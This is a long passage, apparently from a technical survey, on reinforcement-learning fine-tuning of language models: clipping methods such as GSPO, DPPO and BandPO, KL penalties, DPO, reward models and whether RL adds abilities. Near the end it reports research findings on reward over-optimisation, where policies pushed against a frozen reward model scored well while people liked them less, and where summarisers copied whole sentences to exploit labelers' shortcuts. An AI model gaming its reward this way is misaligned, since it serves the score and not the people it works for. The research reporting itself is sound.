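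Alibaba's researchers replaced the token ratio altogether. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, reasoned that if the reward applies to a whole answer, the limit should too. Their method, GSPO, computes one ratio for an answer y of |y| tokens:

s = ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Because averaging over a long answer keeps s close to 1, Zheng and colleagues clipped it to the range 0.9997 to 1.0004. Within that range, a 1,000-token answer can become between about three quarters and 1.5 times as probable as before.

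Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four gradient steps per batch. The model is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After one gradient step, roughly 10% of the experts the model used for the same answer had changed, so the token ratios fluctuated. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers stored the old choice of experts and reused it. GSPO did not need this, and it learned faster than GRPO, even though GRPO's clip ranges had been carefully tuned.

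Later researchers questioned parts of this explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on another Qwen3-30B-A3B model that kept GSPO's clipping but didn't weight the gradient by s. The learning curves with and without this weighting mostly overlapped, so the benefit probably comes from the clipping. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole line of reasoning as one unit.

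GSPO also keeps PPO's bias against rare tokens. If only one token's probability changes in a 1,000-token answer, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves s to 1.0046, well past the limit, and GSPO can exclude the whole answer. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves s only to 0.9998, which is inside the range.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Laboratories usually run the model they are training on two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron computes the gradients. The two engines round numbers and carry out some operations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may also send the same token to different experts.

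The data is therefore slightly off-policy before training has changed anything. The 2017 benchmarks had no close counterpart to this problem, and in ordinary PPO every ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on a batch. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.0010 and the training engine gives it 0.0013, the ratio starts at 1.3, so even with Clip-Higher the token would add nothing to the update from a good answer. When Qi and colleagues compared the engines' probabilities for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the ratios varied widely for rare tokens, while the absolute differences stayed stable.

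The mismatch can stop training from working. During work on MiniMax-M1, a difference in precision between the two engines kept the reward from rising until MiniMax's engineers corrected it. A common remedy is to have the training engine recompute the old policy's probabilities and measure the ratio from those. Each ratio then starts at 1 again, but the clipping rule no longer accounts for the difference between the engines. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could skip this recomputation, since small discrepancies matter less for the probability of a whole answer.

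### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues went back to the theory behind the trust region. TRPO's guarantee is useless when γ is 1, as it normally is for language models, because the penalty has (1−γ)² in its denominator and becomes infinite. For answers of at most T tokens with a single reward at the end, they proved instead that

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξT(T−1) · TV_max²

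Here ξ is the largest absolute reward and TV_max is the largest divergence at any point in an answer. The length T replaces the earlier horizon 1/(1−γ). With ξ = 1, T = 1,000 and TV_max = 0.01, the penalty is about 200, although the average reward cannot change by more than 2. A second version of the bound grows more slowly with length. As with TRPO, the guarantee does not cover the limits researchers use in practice.

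Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) stops a token's gradient when the update is pushing the token's ratio further from 1 and the divergence already exceeds a limit δ. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version estimates the divergence using only |π(a) − μ(a)| for the chosen token. A version that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

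With δ = 0.15, DPPO lets the rare token in the earlier example keep rising but stops the common one from falling further. With δ = 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their large experiments, DPPO would also allow the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80. A token whose probability starts below δ can fall to zero without reaching the limit.

Their stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy in training. They trained in BFloat16, a low-precision number format, to expose numerical problems, and took four gradient steps per batch.

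- DPPO came close to a perfect score.
- Training with no limit collapsed, and so did CISPO, as the mismatch between the engines grew.
- A PPO variant that measured its ratios from recomputed probabilities also collapsed. DPPO did too when Qi and colleagues changed it in the same way.

They then looked for the updates that caused the damage. Starting from the method with no limit, they blocked updates to a token only if it was in a bad answer and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This alone kept training stable, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not keep training stable.

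Another experiment tested whether clipping slows learning. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and Clip-Higher, then removed the clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster, and removing both the upper and lower limits worked better than removing either alone. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but, contrary to the reasoning behind Clip-Higher, brought little extra speed. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed.

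They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in another Qwen model. The lists include "Wait", "However" and "Since", which agrees with MiniMax's account, but also "the", commas and digits. Common tokens will appear in any such count, so the lists are weaker evidence than the experiment.

In five larger experiments, on an 8-billion-parameter model and several versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, DPPO learned faster than both CISPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with higher AIME scores. CISPO collapsed in one experiment and GRPO in another. DPPO also beat both baselines when they replayed the inference engine's choice of experts and DPPO did not.

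DPPO also outperformed GRPO when trained on a learned reward. After 150 steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, its average reward was 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general instructions and corrects for length, DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons and GRPO 77.1%. Later versions of the DPPO model had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores.

The results for CISPO conflict with a 2025 comparison, cited in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent algorithms. The mismatch between training and inference engines may explain the difference. MiniMax had corrected its mismatch, while Qi and colleagues set up their stability test to expose it. In their larger experiments, CISPO collapsed outright in a run without expert replay.

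### BandPO and DRPO

BandPO, which Li and colleagues published a month after DPPO, starts from a limit δ on divergence and derives the clip range it implies for each token. For total variation, the range is 1 ± δ/p, where p is the token's old probability, which is equivalent to DPPO's simplest rule. In their experiments, Li and colleagues used KL divergence, which gives essentially the same rule as DPPO's KL version, and both teams set the KL limit at 0.05. BandPO is therefore a partial check on DPPO by another group using other models.

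They took four gradient steps per batch and repeated every experiment three times. The scores are average accuracies on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

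BandPO consistently beats plain GRPO. Its lead over Clip-Higher is smaller and depends partly on tuning. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 20.4 with a limit of 0.03 and 20.3 with a limit of 0.10, both slightly below Clip-Higher.

BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO did, but different ones. In the first 50 steps of GRPO training, as much as 60% of all clipping happened when tokens with a probability below 0.2 hit the upper limit. Such clipping almost disappeared under BandPO, and the policy's entropy settled at about 0.2, compared with 0.02 under GRPO.

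Yao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DPPO, changed what happens at the limit. PPO and DPPO only stop the gradient there. In their method, DRPO, an update that moves a token away from its old probability gets the weight

w = 1 − |π(a) − μ(a)| / δ

The weight shrinks as the token approaches the limit and turns negative beyond it, which reverses the push. The paper gives DRPO's threshold as 12.5. If 12.5 were δ, the weight would never fall below 0.92 and the method would hardly restrain the policy, so it is probably the multiplier 1/δ.

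DRPO matched or beat every alternative in six settings. Two of these used FP8, an even coarser number format that widens the gap between the engines. GRPO often collapsed early in the low-precision settings.

### When clipping hardly matters

If the sampling and training engines assign the same probabilities and training takes only one gradient step per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping changes little when training comes close to these conditions, as in Ahmadian and colleagues' test, where it affected under 5% of the loss. Even with the much longer answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GRPO clipped only about a hundredth as many tokens as GSPO.

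Yao and colleagues also found that training with no limit sometimes did very well, and that a poorly chosen limit could be worse than none. But in three of their six settings, performance dropped during training without a limit. On a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

The training conditions account for much of the disagreement.

| Work | Training conditions | Gradient steps per batch | Finding |
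|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter model, short dialogue replies | 2 | Removing clipping did no harm |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts model, long reasoning | 4 | Clipping whole answers beat clipping tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 4 | Limits based on probability beat a fixed ratio |
| Qi and colleagues, stability test | 1.5-billion-parameter model, low precision | 4 | Training without a limit collapsed |
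| *DAPO* | 32-billion-parameter model, long reasoning | 16 | A higher upper limit added 2 points |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Mixture-of-experts model, long reasoning | 16 | Clipping dropped words that redirect reasoning |

When answers are short and training takes only one or two steps per batch, PPO's inherited clip range is harmless and probably unnecessary. The choice of limit matters more with long answers, several steps per batch, mixture-of-experts models or low-precision arithmetic.

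The share of tokens a method clips is a poor guide to whether clipping matters. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and learned faster. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, blocking at most 0.5% of updates prevented a collapse. Researchers have not settled on a replacement for PPO's rule. The methods compared in *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026) still include capped token weights, PPO-style clipping and the rejection of whole answers.

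## What changes when training starts from a capable model

PPO's clipping rule limits how fast a policy changes, wherever the policy starts. But games and text differ most in their starting point. The 2013 Atari agent could learn from a random start because random joystick moves occasionally break a brick in Breakout. A language model that started by choosing tokens at random would not learn, because hardly any of the roughly 10¹¹³ possible 24-token continuations in GPT-2's vocabulary are English.

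Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible text common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this both helps and limits RL. A pretrained model produces enough good answers for RL to reward, but nearly all of its samples resemble what it already writes. An answer that differs from these is usually nonsense and gets a low score, so training pushes the model back towards its usual answers.

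### Exploration and gradient noise

A variant of the two-action policy shows how much easier learning becomes when the model starts out capable. Suppose A is a correct answer that scores 1 and B is a wrong answer that scores 0. The policy picks A with probability p, and the baseline is the average score, also p. Ignoring the learning rate, REINFORCE changes θ by (1 − p)² after a correct answer and by p² after a wrong one. At p = 0.5 both are 0.25, so every sample gives the same update, with no noise. At p = 0.001 the update is 0.998 after a correct answer and 0.000001 after a wrong one. Learning then depends almost entirely on whether the policy happens to sample a correct answer, which it does about once in a thousand tries, and the standard deviation of the update is about 32 times its average.

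This supports Ahmadian and colleagues' view that fine-tuned language models seldom face the noise PPO guards against, but only for prompts that the model can sometimes answer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can't. They rewarded several models only when they wrote one exact film quote about life and a box of chocolates.

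| Model | Wrote the quote before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, learned nothing from RL because it never produced the quote. After Clay and colleagues fine-tuned a copy to write the quote 42.8% of the time, RL raised the rate to 100%.

On Atari, RL trained an agent that had to discover its behaviour from scratch and had no existing abilities to damage. A language model already produces many of the answers we want, at least occasionally, so RL has to make those answers common without damaging the rest of what the model learned.

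### The KL penalty from melodies to GPT-2

The main addition for this purpose came from work on music generation. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. The network's melodies wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The researchers then used RL to reward the network for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key, and for choosing notes that were likely under a frozen copy of the original network. Two of their three methods penalized the full KL divergence from that copy.

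Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison network trained on the music rules alone chose notes to which the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026. Random choice among the 38 possible notes would give the same average, so this network had kept almost nothing it learned from the songs. The frozen copy did not make up for a poor reward, though. In a second experiment, on drug-like molecules, Jaques and colleagues had to add rules by hand after seeing that the model could score well by generating long chains of carbon atoms.

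Jaques and another team applied the method to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They trained chatbots on recorded conversations and based the rewards on signs that the human partner had responded well. People rated the bots trained with a KL penalty significantly higher than the baselines. These bots became more polite and cheerful while still writing plausible sentences.

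Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty for three purposes: variety, coherence and staying where the reward model was reliable. Splitting it in two shows how it encourages variety and coherence:

β · KL(π‖ρ) = −β · (entropy of π) − β · E[ log ρ(y) ]

Keeping the left side small favours varied text through the first term and text that the reference model ρ makes likely through the second.

PPO's limit resets with every batch, so a token whose probability rises 20% each time can go from 0.001 to near certainty in 38 batches without leaving the clip range. By then the KL penalty would reduce the reward for a thousandfold increase each time the token appeared, but the penalty doesn't limit any single gradient step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the penalised reward as the target and PPO as a practical way of approaching it. The KL penalty therefore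 changes which policy training should end with, while PPO's limit affects how training gets there.

### The best policy under the penalty

That end point has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

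The quantities ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

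Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the first answer's weight stays at 0.9 and the second's becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.739. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.639, gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

| β | Answer with reward 0 | Answer with reward 1 | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
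| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, it stays at zero whatever its reward, but an answer that is merely rare can become much more likely. If the better answer starts at one in a million and β is 0.05, the optimum gives it a probability of 99.8%. In practice the obstacle is sampling, because training cannot reward an answer that the model never produces.

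Real training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a task with a known reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their policies still got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### RLHF as Bayesian updating

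The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat it as an actual case of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence about what people want, and π* is the posterior. Maximizing J minimizes KL(π‖π*), so RL with a KL penalty is a form of *variational inference*, which makes a model as close as possible to a posterior that is too hard to compute directly.

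Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a penalty. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts tied for the highest score. They call this *distribution collapse*, and it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. In a game, one winning move is enough, but a chatbot that answered every request for a poem with the same poem would have lost variety, even if that poem were the best available.

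They also point out that other methods match a target distribution without RL and work about as well, whereas RL without the penalty degrades the text. They conclude that matching a distribution explains RLHF's success and that RL is a poor framework for the problem. The first conclusion is persuasive for preference training, where variety matters. But when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, a policy that settles on one correct solution has done what its developers asked.

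The Bayesian reading also offers little guidance on choosing settings, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't explain why reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Its "evidence" comes from the reward model, so it is only as accurate as that model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence. The formal result does not cover early stopping, though it may still roughly describe what happens.

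### Preference training without an RL loop

If we know the form of the best policy, we can also work backwards from a policy to the reward it would be best for. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z

The sum Z runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to interpret comparisons, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt and share the same Z, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) and

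d = β log( π*(y₁) / ρ(y₁) ) − β log( π*(y₂) / ρ(y₂) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaces π* with the model being trained, which then also serves as its own reward model, and adjusts it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Before training, the model equals the reference, so d is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. In the worked example with β = 0.5, the trained policy gives d = 0.5 × log(0.451/0.1) − 0.5 × log(0.549/0.9) = 1, which is the difference between the two rewards.

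This is why DPO can skip the reward model and RL and use ordinary supervised learning on pairs of answers instead. The KL penalty remains, through ρ and β. The DPO paper says this involves no loss of generality, which is true of the optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are enough comparisons. With a limited dataset the methods can differ, because PPO samples and scores answers from the current model while DPO trains only on the recorded ones. The paper leaves open how well DPO generalises beyond its data compared with an explicit reward model.

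### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

When developers turned to mathematics and code in 2025, several removed the KL penalty. Yue and colleagues also removed it "to avoid constraining model learning", following DAPO and Oat-Zero, another GRPO-style recipe. Ziegler's purposes for the penalty suggest why this was reasonable. A program that checks final answers works equally well on unfamiliar text, so the policy doesn't need to stay near a reward model's training examples. Incoherent reasoning rarely leads to correct answers, so rewarding correct answers also encourages coherence.

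Length is another reason, because a KL penalty on the whole answer grows with the number of tokens. Suppose a useful change in reasoning style adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token. That comes to 1.2 nats over a 24-token continuation, but 500 over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, the penalty on the longer answer would be 15 points, while a correct answer earns 1.

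Varied output is harder to give up. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained with a small penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) was about as accurate on a single attempt as one trained without it, but much less likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. This is the opposite of what the entropy argument predicts, but a single comparison is weak evidence about penalties in general.

Some work dropped the penalty, but *Scaling Up RL* kept it and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The policy can then move any distance from its starting point over a long run, much as it can under PPO's limit, though the resets are much further apart.

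### Evidence that RL only makes answers more reliable

Game-playing agents found strategies that nobody had shown them. Yue and colleagues asked whether language models do the same, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Pass@k with a large k therefore includes problems the model can solve but rarely does, while pass@1 mostly reflects the problems it solves reliably.

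In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

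RL more than quadrupled single-attempt accuracy on the training problems, but the share of those problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. After step 150, the model improved mostly on the training problems.

Similar crossovers also appeared in code generation and visual reasoning, and with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, the RL-trained model solved 19 of 30 problems, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. The choice of algorithm made little difference. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k.

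The evidence that RL added no new abilities is stronger here than the evidence that it removed any. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms in short runs, all six scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, an easier set of problems. Lucky guesses could also inflate the base model's score on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and found at least one valid solution for most of the problems. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then makes another error of 100 that cancels the first. Guessing can hardly explain the coding results, since code has to pass a set of tests.

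Other experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after RL. The base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models fine-tuned to reason only forwards or only backwards stalled at about 60% and 50% on harder problems. A model fine-tuned on both strategies did better with RL because it could learn which one suited each problem.

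RL can raise benchmark scores even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its accuracy on mathematics tests rose. They suggest that random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, which for this model was often correct. Similar training cut the accuracy of OLMo 3, another open model, on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%. A higher benchmark score after RL therefore does not by itself show that a model learned something new from the reward.

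### Longer training and more informative rewards

One reply is that the runs were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites a 2025 project, ProRL, for the claim that models trained with prolonged RL can solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. A separate report, *Scaling Up RL*, says that long training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These average gains do not settle the dispute, because they could come from the model more reliably producing answers it could already reach.

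Abdulsalam and colleagues built a test where they could check every step. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The base model solved 17.5% of the test problems in 1,024 attempts and none at the two hardest levels, whereas the RL-trained model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

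During reinforcement learning, the model learned to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", a shortcut absent from its pretraining. These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at about 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed them. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first but levelled off, partly because it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in those attempts. Reinforcement learning discourages these steps because it compares successes with failures.

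This is good evidence that RL can build new procedures out of old ones. But the base model couldn't solve the problems partly because of the token limit, and with more tokens it might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to their small model.

Clay and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, either with that reward or with partial credit for reaching any of five steps in a known solution. They also used supervised fine-tuning to make two copies of the model, one more likely to give the right answer and one almost unable to give it.

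| | Copy made more likely to succeed | Unmodified model | Copy made unable to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0% |
| RL, right or wrong only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| RL, with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Partial credit helped the unmodified model greatly. Clay and colleagues say this contradicts the view that RL only strengthens what the base model can already do. But a model that succeeds 3.92% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would already have counted this problem as within its reach. The copy that started at 0% is a better test of whether RL can add a new ability. It earned more partial credit during training but never reached the right answer. Scoring the steps also required knowing the solution in advance.

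In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models more direct outside help. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rose by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues had found, so the gain depended on the teacher as well as on RL.

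The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. But if RL makes a one-in-a-billion solution routine, the user has in practice gained a new ability. The experiments suggest that ordinary RL with a right-or-wrong reward seldom achieves this in a few hundred steps, and that longer training, partial credit or a teacher's examples can take a model further.

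By late 2026, the strongest language models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Developers train these models with far more RL than any of these experiments used, and the pretraining data could not have contained the solutions. Either RL at that scale adds new procedures, or combining familiar steps reliably enough can produce new mathematics. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right, because the models also had more pretraining and more computing time for each problem. But the results do show that any limit a base model sets is far above what the small models in these studies could reach.

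## What replaced the game score

The behavior RL draws out of a capable model depends on the reward. In Breakout, the emulator keeps the score. It counts a brick the same way after ten million frames as after one, and reading the score takes almost no compute. Summaries and advice have no built-in score, so researchers fitted one to human choices. They assumed that people's preferences fit on one scale, that labelers share those preferences, and that the fitted score stays accurate as the policy changes.

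### Fitting a score to comparisons

A reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a single number, r(x,y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues had already used for clips of robots and games, the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

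averaged over all comparisons. Here y_w is the answer the labeler chose and y_l the one the labeler rejected.

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeler will pick A. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler picks B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second, and the slope of the loss is 0.31 and 0.69 respectively. When 69% of labelers pick A, these adjustments balance and the gap stays at 0.8. The fitted gap therefore reflects how often people choose one answer over the other, which may differ from how much better they think it is.

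Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, and only the difference between the answers' scores matters, so the data doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. A Breakout score of 168 means the same thing in every game, but a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. This isn't a problem for RLOO and GRPO, because they compare answers only within a prompt.

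### One scale for many people

Ziegler and colleagues measured how often people agreed on which of four story continuations was the most positive. Two authors agreed 62% of the time, an author and a hired labeler 44%, and two hired labelers 38%, compared with 25% by chance. The authors agreed with each other about as often on Reddit summaries. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because all four texts came from the same model and were often alike. Ziegler and colleagues also called summary quality "multidimensional". One summary may be accurate but miss a point while another covers everything clumsily, and each labeler has to decide which fault is worse.

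The standard reward model treats all such disagreement as noise around a score that everyone shares. Suppose that 60% of labelers firmly prefer detailed answers and 40% firmly prefer short ones. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two kinds of answer, the same gap it would learn if every labeler chose the detailed answer 60% of the time. It predicts the 60/40 split exactly. But if the reference model writes both kinds equally often and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty writes the detailed answer 98% of the time and the short answer, which 40% of labelers prefer, only 2% of the time.

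Sometimes no scale fits the labelers' preferences. If one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace such problems to the foundations of RLHF, which combines costs, rewards and preferences even though they are different kinds of thing. An engineer chooses a cost for a machine to minimise and a game supplies a reward, but a preference belongs to a person and can depend on the alternatives available. They also criticise developers for crediting reward models with much of RLHF's success while publishing very little about them.

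Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF reviews several ways to model differences between labelers. The mildest multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a reliability number for each labeler. With a gap of 1, a labeler with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 only 62%. This allows for carelessness but still assumes that everyone judges by the same score. Personalised reward models fit different scores to different people or groups, so they can represent disagreement over detail. Someone then has to decide whether the policy should serve the average person, each group or each user, and collecting more comparisons won't settle that.

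Another approach drops the score and trains the policy directly on the probability that people prefer its answers to the reference model's. This objective makes sense even when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one version of the objective has the same best policy as PPO and DPO.

### Feedback that follows the policy

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. RL then changes the policy until it writes other kinds of answers, which the reward model also has to score. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the human feedback at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. The researchers concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning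 rather than provided statically". Their own system requested comparisons throughout training, but less often as training went on.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this to text. They trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times while it ran, each time on all the labels collected so far. PPO paused whenever the labelers fell behind schedule. They also trained comparison policies with labels collected only on the original GPT-2's output. The two approaches did equally well on the style tasks. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, people preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback in 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Each figure rests on one training run per policy, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

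Collecting feedback continuously was hard, however, because a bug in data collection, reward modelling or RL broke the whole process. By the time the quality checks caught a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. Labelers also seem to have checked accuracy by looking for copied text, which is quick. This was a larger problem, and because of the pace, the team noticed it too late to discourage it. The final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

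The team therefore recommended working in batches: collect comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it while PPO runs, then collect comparisons on the new policy and repeat. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches entirely in 2020. They also showed why a frozen reward model needs replacing. They trained policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation people liked them less while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human judgement.

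Large developers then repeated the cycle many times. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare the newest policy's answers, then retrained the reward model and the policy on the enlarged dataset. They expected this to help most with the highest-quality answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first policy writes few very good answers, so the first reward model has little data for learning to tell them apart. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained on a fixed dataset.

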